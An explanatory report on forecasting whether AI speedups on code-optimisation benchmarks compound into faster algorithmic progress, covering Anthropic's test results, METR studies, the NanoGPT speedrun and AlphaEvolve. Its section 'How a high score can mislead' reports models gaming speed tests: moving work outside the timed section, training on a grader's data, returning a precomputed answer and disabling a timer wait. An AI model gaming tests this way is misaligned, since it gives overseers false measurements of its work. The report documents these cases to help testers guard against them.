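# Forecasting AI-driven research: can speedups on code-optimisation tasks compound into faster algorithmic progress?

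## What a forecast of AI-driven research speed has to predict

AI-driven research is research on artificial intelligence in which AI models do part of the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents at the companies building advanced models now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities. This could create a feedback loop in which better models do more research and that research produces better models. Anyone forecasting the pace of AI progress has to judge how strong that loop is.

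Some of the most striking public evidence on AI-driven research speed comes from small code-optimisation tasks, in which a model gets working code and must make it run faster while still passing correctness checks. The benchmark speedup is the starting code's running time divided by the running time of the model's version. If the original took 60 seconds and the new version takes 2, the speedup is 30x. A forecaster needs several conversions to get from this measure of one program to the pace of AI research, which is the rate at which the capabilities of a whole company or field change over years.

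### Training, compute and better methods

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, such as sample conversations or programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

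Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that report. More training compute has generally produced more capable models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

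Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. It may come from a new model design, cleaner training text or a better-tuned training procedure. The name is a little misleading, because the usual estimates also count better data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. An innovation shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the compute multiplier, the factor by which the innovation cuts the compute needed for a given capability. The shift can also be measured upwards, as more capability from the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed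 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022. If methods improve 3x a year, the same model needs only about 1,000 of them in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this effect to having more hardware.

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying training compute by all the compute multipliers found so far. A run of 10²⁵ operations that uses a 2x innovation and a 1.5x innovation has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. Growth rates also multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth of 4.1x a year in the training compute of notable models. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, effective compute grows about 12x a year, which agrees with the "over 10x" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

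If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, methods would improve 9x a year instead of 3x, because two years' worth of tripling would fit into one. Effective compute would grow about 37x a year instead of 12x. That is 5.2 doublings a year instead of 3.6, only 1.4 times as fast, because algorithmic progress is just one of the two parts of effective compute. A forecast that "AI progress will double" therefore needs to specify which quantity it means.

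The normal pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, and a newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. One narrow measure gives a slower rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

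Compute multipliers also pose a conceptual problem, because they may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at thirty times that scale. The study's extrapolation attributes most of the algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, much of the apparently steady progress came from running a few discoveries on ever larger computers, and faster research would not speed up that part. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the extrapolation runs to 10²³.

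Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, complicates the concept in another way. It can make an existing capability far cheaper to use without adding any that the larger model lacked.

### From a benchmark speedup to faster progress

The argument that code-optimisation results foretell faster AI progress runs through six steps:

1. A model achieves a large benchmark speedup on a code-optimisation task.
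2. The same skill makes real training code faster, at the scale and on the hardware that a leading developer uses.
3. Researchers get more done. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the useful output of a researcher's working time, with no change in compute.
4. The whole research effort, labour and compute together, makes progress faster. That factor is the research speedup.
5. Algorithmic progress quickens, so compute multipliers accumulate at a higher rate.
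6. Developers use the new methods to train better models, which return to the first step with more skill.

Most of a speedup measured on a test program can be lost at each step between that program and faster research. Engineers at a large developer have already tuned its training code, because wasted chip-hours cost money, so a model may find far less room for improvement there than in a test program. Researchers also spend only part of their time making code faster. If a researcher spends a fifth of the week on it and that time falls to zero, output rises by at most a quarter.

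Research also needs experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and making researchers faster does not increase its supply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list limited compute as one of four frictions, along with diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Diminishing returns weaken the link from research speedup to algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Slow processes weaken the link back to the first step, since a training run can take three months or more. The new model also has to be better at research in particular. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI might improve at certain kinds of optimisation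 while other kinds of algorithmic improvement hold the loop back.

Their paper also gives a way to consider the losses together. It measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input, and multiplies the elasticities along a loop to get the loop's strength. If each of the five links between the six steps has an elasticity of one half, a one per cent improvement at the start comes back as 0.03 per cent. The result need not be small, because a link with an elasticity above one amplifies what reaches it. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate for every link, and one very weak link can cancel several strong ones.

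Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the researcher uplift needed for better software alone to double the pace of overall capabilities progress. Compute multipliers would have to accumulate perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding those multipliers, researcher uplift must be roughly the square of that acceleration. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at four to nine times. At the top of that range, a ninefold uplift makes compute multipliers accumulate three times as fast, which only doubles the pace of capabilities progress. These figures rest on a very simple model, but they show how much a speedup can shrink over those two steps.

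Faster training code can also help more directly, without going through the researchers. If a model makes a developer's real training code run 1.5 times as fast, the developer gets 1.5 times as much training from each chip-hour. A forecaster who counts arithmetic operations instead may see no change, because the new code may do the same arithmetic in less time. The developer keeps this gain, but it happens only once. The pace of progress stays higher only if such gains keep arriving more often than they used to.

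### Four outcomes

A forecast depends more on how often speedups arrive, and for how long, than on the size of the first one. If efficiency, meaning the capability developers get from a given amount of training compute, normally grows 3x a year, it reaches 27x after three years. The 3x is a round number from the low end of published estimates, and a higher figure would widen every gap below.

A one-off gain adds one extra improvement, 1.5x in this example, and leaves the yearly pace unchanged. A transient speedup raises the pace until the new gains are used up; in the example, the pace doubles for one year, giving 9x instead of 3x, and then returns to 3x. A lasting speedup keeps the doubled pace for all three years. In a compounding speedup, the results of each round raise the pace of the next, so the yearly gain grows from 3x in the first year to 9x in the second and 81x in the third.

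| Outcome | Growth in each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 3x, 3x, 3x | 3x | 9x | 27x |
| One-off gain | 4.5x, 3x, 3x | 4.5x | 13.5x | 40.5x |
| Transient speedup | 9x, 3x, 3x | 9x | 27x | 81x |
| Lasting speedup | 9x, 9x, 9x | 9x | 81x | 729x |
| Compounding speedup | 3x, 9x, 81x | 3x | 27x | 2,187x |

The last column can be converted into time. The one-off gain puts developers a little over four months ahead of the normal schedule. The transient speedup gives them a one-year lead, which they keep. The lasting speedup fits six years of normal progress into three years. The compounding speedup fits seven years of normal progress into the same period, with most of that progress coming in the final year.

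In the middle columns, the transient and lasting speedups are identical after one year. After two years, the transient and compounding speedups have both reached 27x, although the transient one is about to grow 3x and the compounding one 81x. A forecaster cannot distinguish these cases from the total efficiency gain so far, or from one year's measurement of a doubled pace. The forecaster needs the pace at several dates and some account of what is driving it.

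A lasting speedup is also harder to get than its row of constant 9x values suggests. As Cotra points out, faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, the pace would jump and later fall back, so the speedup would be transient even though the uplift was permanent. Formal models make a similar distinction. Tadepalli defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as growth that keeps accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, which excludes both a temporary rise in the growth rate and a rate that settles at a constant.

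No compounding speedup can follow the table's rule for long, because a fourth year would require a gain of 6,561x in twelve months. Cunningham and colleagues note that elasticities can change as bottlenecks appear, so a loop may sustain its own acceleration only for a while. Forecasters who predict compounding should therefore state how long they expect it to last.

### Why the question matters now

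AI companies now report large benchmark speedups, such as an average of about 52x in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The company therefore has to decide what counts as a sustained pace while the acceleration is still under way.

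Governments face the same judgement with less information. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, but says it might also slow down. In January 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop where experts disagreed about how rapid and how large the effects of automation would be. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. Much of the data that could show whether one is likely, such as how companies divide their research spending between people and compute, exists only inside the companies.

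## Reading a speedup reported on a code-optimisation task

A benchmark speedup depends on how slow the starting code was as much as on how fast the model's version is. A score of 50x can come from excellent work on decent code or from routine repairs to careless code. To tell which, a reader needs to know six things:

- The starting code. A program that uses one of a processor's sixteen cores offers an easy gain that a tuned program does not.
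- The correctness check. A loose check lets through code that is fast because it skips some of the work.
- The hardware. A change that helps a great deal on one processor may do nothing on another.
- The budget. An agent that works for a week has more chances to find an improvement than one that stops after an hour. It also uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for a model's work.
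- The number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
- The human reference, meaning how much faster a skilled person made the same code and how long that took.

### Anthropic's test of training speed

The most widely quoted results come from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models. The company gives Claude code that trains a small language model, and Claude repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it.

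Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the set-up. The program trains its small model on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. An expert's reference solution ran 4x as fast as the starting code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve this speedup.

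Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.993x speedup, less than the expert's, although its best attempts passed 4x. Some posts misdate this result to 2024, which makes the later rise look half as fast as it was. In April 2026 Anthropic reported speedups of 16.53x for Claude Opus 4.5, 34x for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.91x for Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppose the starting code takes 100 minutes, the expert's version takes 25, and Mythos Preview's takes 1.9. The model's speedup is 13 times the expert's, but it saves only about 23 more minutes because the expert's version already saves 75. A researcher who wants to run as many experiments as possible can run 13 times as many in a day with the model's version as with the expert's, while one who needs a single result by the afternoon would be happy with either.

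A third way to compare speedups is to count doublings. The expert's 4x is two doublings, and 52x is 5.7, because 2^5.7 is about 52. This scale is fairer when improvements multiply, because it gives equal credit to two independent changes that each halve the running time, even though the second saves half as many minutes. On the raw scale, going from 26x to 52x counts thirteen times as much as going from 2x to 4x, although each step halves the running time. Doublings are a less fair measure of effort, since later ones are usually harder to find, and they don't show how many chip-hours a change will save.

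Whatever scale is used, the speedup still depends on the starting code. If a production team began with similar code and has already made it 40x as fast, a model that finds mostly the same improvements and stops at 52x adds only 1.3x to the team's version, cutting a 2.5-minute run to 1.9 minutes. The gain could be larger if the model found improvements the team had missed, or zero if the team had already found everything the model would. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on the room for improvement in the starting code and should not be taken for a real-world training speedup. The company considers the comparison between models on the same code more informative.

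The reported speedup also depends on the averaging method. Anthropic takes the fastest version in each trial that passes every check, then averages the speedups across trials. Large speedups pull this average up. Two trials at 100x and 4x average 52x. But if the starting code takes 100 minutes, the new versions take 1 minute and 25 minutes, so the total falls from 200 minutes to 26, an overall speedup of 7.7x. The geometric mean, which averages the number of doublings, is 20x. Two models with the same average can therefore differ a good deal in the speedup a user would get from a typical attempt.

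### The corrected scores and the harder version

Anthropic revised its whole series of speedups in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. The company had discovered that its virtual machines could run on any of several types of processor, so each speedup depended partly on which type a trial got. Measuring speedup as a ratio does not cancel this out, because optimised code may use processor features that the starting code did not. In June 2026 the company held the processor type constant and ran about 30 trials for each of ten models.

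| Model | Earlier score | June 2026 re-run | Re-run in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.84x | 3.34x | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.55x | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 30.75x | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33x | 35.52x | 5.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91x | 60.81x | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77x | 50.67x | 5.7 |
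| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x | 6.1 |

Some scores barely moved, but Sonnet 4.6's rose by 59%. The earlier figures also do not always agree. The Mythos 5 card lists Mythos Preview's earlier score as 42.42x, while Mythos Preview's own card gives 51.91x. The Mythos 5 card also lists 30.09x for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already updated to 34x after finding a bug that limited how much text some models could process at once. The Sonnet 4.6 card printed 16.53x by mistake. A gap of less than about 1.6x between two of the older scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. These errors are far too small to explain the main trend, in which average speedups on the fixed processor rose from about 4x to 61x in eleven months.

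The correction also changes how the models compared with people. With a speedup of 3.95x, Opus 4 had already roughly matched the expert in May 2025, provided the expert's solution is still 4x as fast on the new processor.

Measured in doublings, the newest gain looks small. Opus 4.5 was 2.1 doublings ahead of Opus 4, and Mythos Preview was another 1.9 ahead of Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came two months later and added 0.2, whereas the average rate over the previous eleven months would have added about 0.7 in that time. The models may have been improving more slowly, or there may have been little left to improve in this program. Scores on one program aren't enough to tell which.

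The average reflects a model's persistence as well as its skill. Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and the transcripts suggest this was because it usually judged the result good enough after one round of follow-up optimisation and stopped. Its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's strongest, so different instructions might have closed much of the gap.

Anthropic added a harder version of the test in July 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 5. It starts from reference code that is already optimised and uses a neutral prompt. On the original test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are practically equal, at 68.54x and 69.61x. On the harder one, Opus 5 reaches 14.19x and Mythos 5 reaches 8.36x. The models evidently differ in a way the original test did not show, though the change of prompt may account for part of the gap.

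The harder version also gives a rough idea of how much faster the program can be made. If the harder version starts from the expert's 4x solution, Opus 5's result is about 57x over the original code and Mythos 5's is about 33x. Neither beats the 69x or so that the models reach from the original code, which is consistent with this program being close to its limit. A 14x speedup over an expert's solution also means that four to eight hours of skilled work missed much of the possible speedup.

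In September 2026, Anthropic did not run its automated research tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1, because the results no longer played a significant part in its safety decisions. The company had designed the tasks to rule out a danger, because a model that could not do them could hardly speed up AI research by much. Once models passed, the tasks no longer offered that reassurance. Passing removes one reason to doubt that a model can speed up research, but does not show that it can.

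### The kernel task and the best of several runs

A kernel is a small program that does one heavily used calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a kernel, but here it reports the best run on the hardest variant instead of an average. The best speedup was 252x for Opus 4.5, 190x for Opus 4.6 and 399x for Mythos Preview. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the average speedup on the training test doubled, while the best kernel speedup fell by a quarter.

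A best-run score rests on a single attempt, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts. If a model has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a 400x solution on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of finding one in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. The score therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. It is the right measure for a developer who needs one fast kernel and can make fifty attempts, have a program check and time them all, and keep the fastest. The average is a better guide when the model will get only one attempt.

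A speedup can depend as much on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it continues, as on the model itself. Opus 4.6 reached 427x with an experimental scaffold, compared with 190x without it. Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour to reach 4x on this task, eight hours to reach 200x and forty hours to reach 300x. The lower result is therefore just under the estimate for eight hours of human work, while the higher one is well above the estimate for forty.

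Those estimates also show how quickly returns can diminish. A person achieves 7.6 doublings in the first eight hours and only 0.6 more in the next thirty-two. The models' recent scores show a similar levelling off. Mythos 5 reached 431x in June 2026, and Opus 5 reached 449x in July, which is only 1.13 times Mythos Preview's result.

### Comparing people and agents on equal terms

The human reference in Anthropic's training test is the speedup for only one amount of working time. Someone who reaches 4x in a day might reach 10x in a week, so any claim that a model beats people at the task needs to specify how long the people had.

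RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, showed how much the time limit matters. It has seven research engineering tasks, some of which ask for faster code and others for a better-performing model. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and rescaled the results so that the starting solution scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. With a total of two hours for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried many ideas quickly and then levelled off, while people started slowly and kept improving. The two-hour results alone would therefore have been misleading about performance at 32 hours, and vice versa. The agents in that study are now two years old, and the time limit at which people overtake agents must have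 changed a lot since.

Another approach is to compare how long people take to reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on narrower material. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a factor of 1.8.

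Fable 5 is the general-access version of Mythos 5, so the pilot compares roughly the same two models as Anthropic's re-run, in which Mythos 5's average speedup was 2.3 times that of Opus 4.6. That factor measures how fast the finished programs run, while the pilot's factor of 1.8 measures how long people took to produce equally fast programs. The pilot's factor is closer to what we need to forecast research speed. It also avoids the choice between raw multiples and doublings, because both groups are judged at the same running time.

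The 2026 Expenditure Horizon study compares humans and agents by cost, looking for the cost at which they reach equal speedups. Cost is a sensible measure for agents because many copies can run at once, so hours mean little. But the result dates quickly, since a cut in token prices changes that cost even if the agents have not improved.

### Starting from code that people have already tuned

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, in the shortest time on a fixed set of eight GPUs. Record holders publish their code and the next competitor starts from it, so the starting point gets harder to beat with every record. The time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. This total speedup of about 15x took about twenty records, with an average speedup of about 1.15x per record.

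The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, released in 2025, turned 19 of the records into tests. In each test, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that people had made to set the next. Some versions included a description of the method. Agents built on the reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

Newer agents get much further without such help. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a branch of the contest about the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, closed 8.1%.

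These percentages are easy to misread next to a figure like 52x. The underlying scores, apparently counts of training steps, are 2,726 for Fable 5 and 2,920 for Opus 5, and lower is better. Together with the percentages, they imply a starting score of about 3,290 and a human record of about 2,600. Fable 5's speedup is therefore about 1.2x, and the human record is about 1.27x. Essentially the same model as Fable 5 averages about 70x on Anthropic's original test. The contrast suggests that speedups can be much smaller when capable people have already optimised the starting code, although the tasks also differ in other ways, since this one concerns only the optimiser.

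The speedrun results also depend on how long each agent ran. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 5 about 36%. Fable 5's final result took 8.7 days of agent time and Opus 5's took 2.9, so much of the final difference may come from the longer run. The scaffold mattered here too. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with one scaffold and 45.8% with another.

METR uses its own version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong performance on this test and information from Anthropic. That judgement covers only work whose success is easy to check.

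FormulaCode tests agents on software that people use, rather than on small training programs. It contains more than 900 performance problems from scientific Python projects, each paired with a fix that an expert wrote. It measures the agent's version on many workloads from the project's own maintainers, which makes it harder to score well by speeding up one case and slowing down the rest. FormulaCode reports that optimising a whole repository remained a major challenge for the leading agents it tested. Much of the work in such a codebase, unlike in a short training script, is finding out which code is slow and what else a change would break.

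### How a high score can mislead

The time measured in a speed test can fall without the program getting faster. In Anthropic's training test, Mythos Preview noticed that the program called one function outside the timed section and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. In a separate forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the trials with such problems, and people checked every top-scoring trial by hand.

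METR described a similar case in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a faster kernel, but it searched the running program for the answer the scoring code had already computed and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish.

One undetected false speedup can greatly inflate the reported result. If 29 trials each reach 50x and a thirtieth reports a false 1,000x, the average rises from 50x to 82x. If the test reports the best run, the score is 1,000x. A careful tester therefore keeps the timer where the model cannot change it, times the whole program, checks the output on new inputs and has someone read the fastest solutions.

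Timing noise causes a milder form of the same problem. During ordinary work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a single run of 7.473 as a new best. That 1.4% improvement, which came from luck alone, hardly matters beside a 50x speedup, but on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a new record may be only a few per cent faster than the last, it could be mistaken for a real improvement.

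Models may also know the answers already, because the speedrun's record-setting code is public. A model trained after a record was set may have read the code and explanations of why it works. In that case, its score measures recall as well as the ability to find something new. Recall can produce a real speedup for a team whose code lacks the known tricks, but it adds nothing to algorithmic progress at a company that already uses them. One way to estimate how much recall contributes to the score is to compare a model's results on records set before its training data ends with its results on later ones. Anthropic's test belongs to an internal suite, so Claude is less likely to have seen the exact solution, but textbooks cover the general techniques for speeding up training code.

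Finally, a test can stop distinguishing between models. A speedup has no maximum score, but every program has a limit to how fast it can run on given hardware, and models whose code is near that limit get similar scores whatever their ability. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 looked the same until Anthropic gave them harder starting code. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader problem, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models can reach the limit on speed tests well before they can do research on their own, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. When scores on an old test flatten, a forecaster should look for results from a harder starting point before concluding that progress has slowed.

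## Checking whether the gain carries over to frontier AI research

Frontier AI research, the work behind the most capable models, differs from a speed test in ways that matter to a forecaster. A frontier developer's training code is already well tuned. Its models are also far larger, and a method that helps a tiny model may help a huge one either less or more. Researchers also have to find something worth trying, whereas a speed test comes with a goal.

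### How much faster production code can get

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. Real programs fall short of the peak, often because the chip is waiting for data from its memory or other chips. Hardware utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves, and it limits how much faster the program can do the same arithmetic. If a training run uses 40% of the peak, better code can make it at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

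The same calculation limits how efficient a test program could have been before it was optimised. The best Claude models make Anthropic's small training program run about 70 times as fast. If the faster version does the same arithmetic, the original used at most 1/70 (1.4%) of the processor's peak speed, far below the 40% in the example above.

A program can get past the limit by doing less arithmetic, for instance by skipping calculations that barely affect the result. It can also use less precise numbers, which many chips process faster. But these changes alter the training, so researchers must check that the model still learns as well as before, and that check may need a large training run.

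The limit is tighter when a model speeds up only part of a program. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction p × (1 − 1/s). Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs automatically, is a real example.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a system in which an engineer supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the results in a database. Later requests to the models include some of the earlier versions, so new changes can build on old ones.

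The team used AlphaEvolve on a kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers when Google trains Gemini. The kernel splits the tables into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables and details of the chip. Experts had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better one. Changing the rule couldn't make the answers wrong, because it affects only how the kernel divides up the work. The team collected table shapes from real use, timed each candidate rule on half of them and kept the other half for a final test.

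The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 19%, of its own running time, so the original kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time (0.01 / 0.19). AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, which are now well out of date. A newer model might find a better rule, but speeding up this kernel could not save more than that 5%.

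A forecaster can convert such gains into time. If methods normally improve 3x a year, cutting training time by 1% is worth about three days of normal progress. Going from 40% utilisation to 100%, which is out of reach in practice, would be worth ten months. About ninety gains the size of AlphaEvolve's would use up that range, and AI could reach that limit much sooner by finding the gains faster.

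AlphaEvolve's other results at Google suggest that expert-tuned code still has room for improvement, but these gains were also modest next to a 70x speedup. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. It made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in Transformer models, 32% faster, even though a compiler had already heavily optimised the code. It also simplified a circuit in a future Google chip, although software used later in the design process found the same simplification independently.

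The saving in engineers' time was much larger. According to Novikov and colleagues, the time needed to optimise the kernel fell from several months of engineering work to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the earlier time as weeks in its public announcement. On either account, AlphaEvolve may do more for research by freeing engineers for other work than by shortening the training run.

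Other companies have since reported larger speedups. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update one year after the launch, describes uses ranging from physics to electricity grids. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of its large transformer models, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, sped up its models for molecular simulation about 4x.

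These companies probably had more room for improvement than Google, since training frontier models is not their business. The figures can't confirm this because they omit how efficiently the starting code used its hardware. Still, this likely difference is a reason not to treat a customer's 2x or 4x gain as a forecast for a frontier developer.

### Methods whose value depends on scale

An AI model can also shorten training by changing the training method so that the small model needs fewer steps to reach the required accuracy. Hardware utilisation does not limit this gain, but it may not be the same size in a large training run.

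The history of language models suggests that scale matters a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain that total as the combined effect of individual improvements. The researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

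Most components were worth less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gives 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9x. The researchers then included published estimates for three things they had not tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. This raised the total to about 76x, which is still almost 300 times too small.

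Scale could explain most of the gap. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, reaching 352x when extrapolated to the size of a large training run in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, multiplies that by 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. That is 11.7 doublings, of which the Transformer contributes 8.5, Chinchilla scaling 1.9 and everything else 1.4.

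Small improvements that work at any scale therefore made up about an eighth of the doublings. An AI agent experimenting on a tiny model is most likely to find improvements of this kind. The gains are real, and some carry over well. Adam, a standard optimiser, seemed to have the same advantage over an older one at every scale the researchers tested. But an agent that finds these improvements faster speeds up what was historically the smallest source of doublings.

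Tests on tiny models can also mislead researchers about which ideas to keep. A method that looks modest or even harmful at small scale may be very valuable in a large run, but an agent that keeps only immediate improvements would discard it. Other methods help less as models grow. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

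The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts Transformer has a constant advantage of about 2x over an ordinary Transformer, so successive models of this type show no algorithmic progress against that baseline. Against an LSTM, the same models appear to improve by 63% a year, but only because each one uses more compute than the last. A forecaster who attributes that 63% to new discoveries will overestimate how much speeding up research could increase it.

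Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect in data on published models. Their statistical model allowed the benefit of extra parameters and extra data to change over the years, but the estimated changes were negligible. The direct experiments seem more informative on this point, because published models got larger over time, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. However, the experiments were small, and their 352x figure is sensitive to small errors in how fast each design improves with scale. When the experimenters varied the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gains.

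Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why this matters for automated research. The usual formula is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under this formula, better algorithms always increase capability. Their extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T.

Suppose A and T are both 10, so both formulas give a capability of 100. Automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10. The usual formula gives 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100, because there is too little compute to make use of the new algorithms. If T later rises to 100, the alternative gives 10,000. If the alternative is right, developers could not benefit from a burst of discoveries until they had more chips.

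Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers expected larger runs and looked for methods that suited them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI agents could look for methods that suit the scale they already had. The pattern is therefore a reason to be cautious about tricks found on tiny models, but it does not prove that progress at fixed compute must be slow.

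### Better training data

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, which may account for much of the total. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's case for this. According to Epoch AI, Millidge points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic (AI-written) text.

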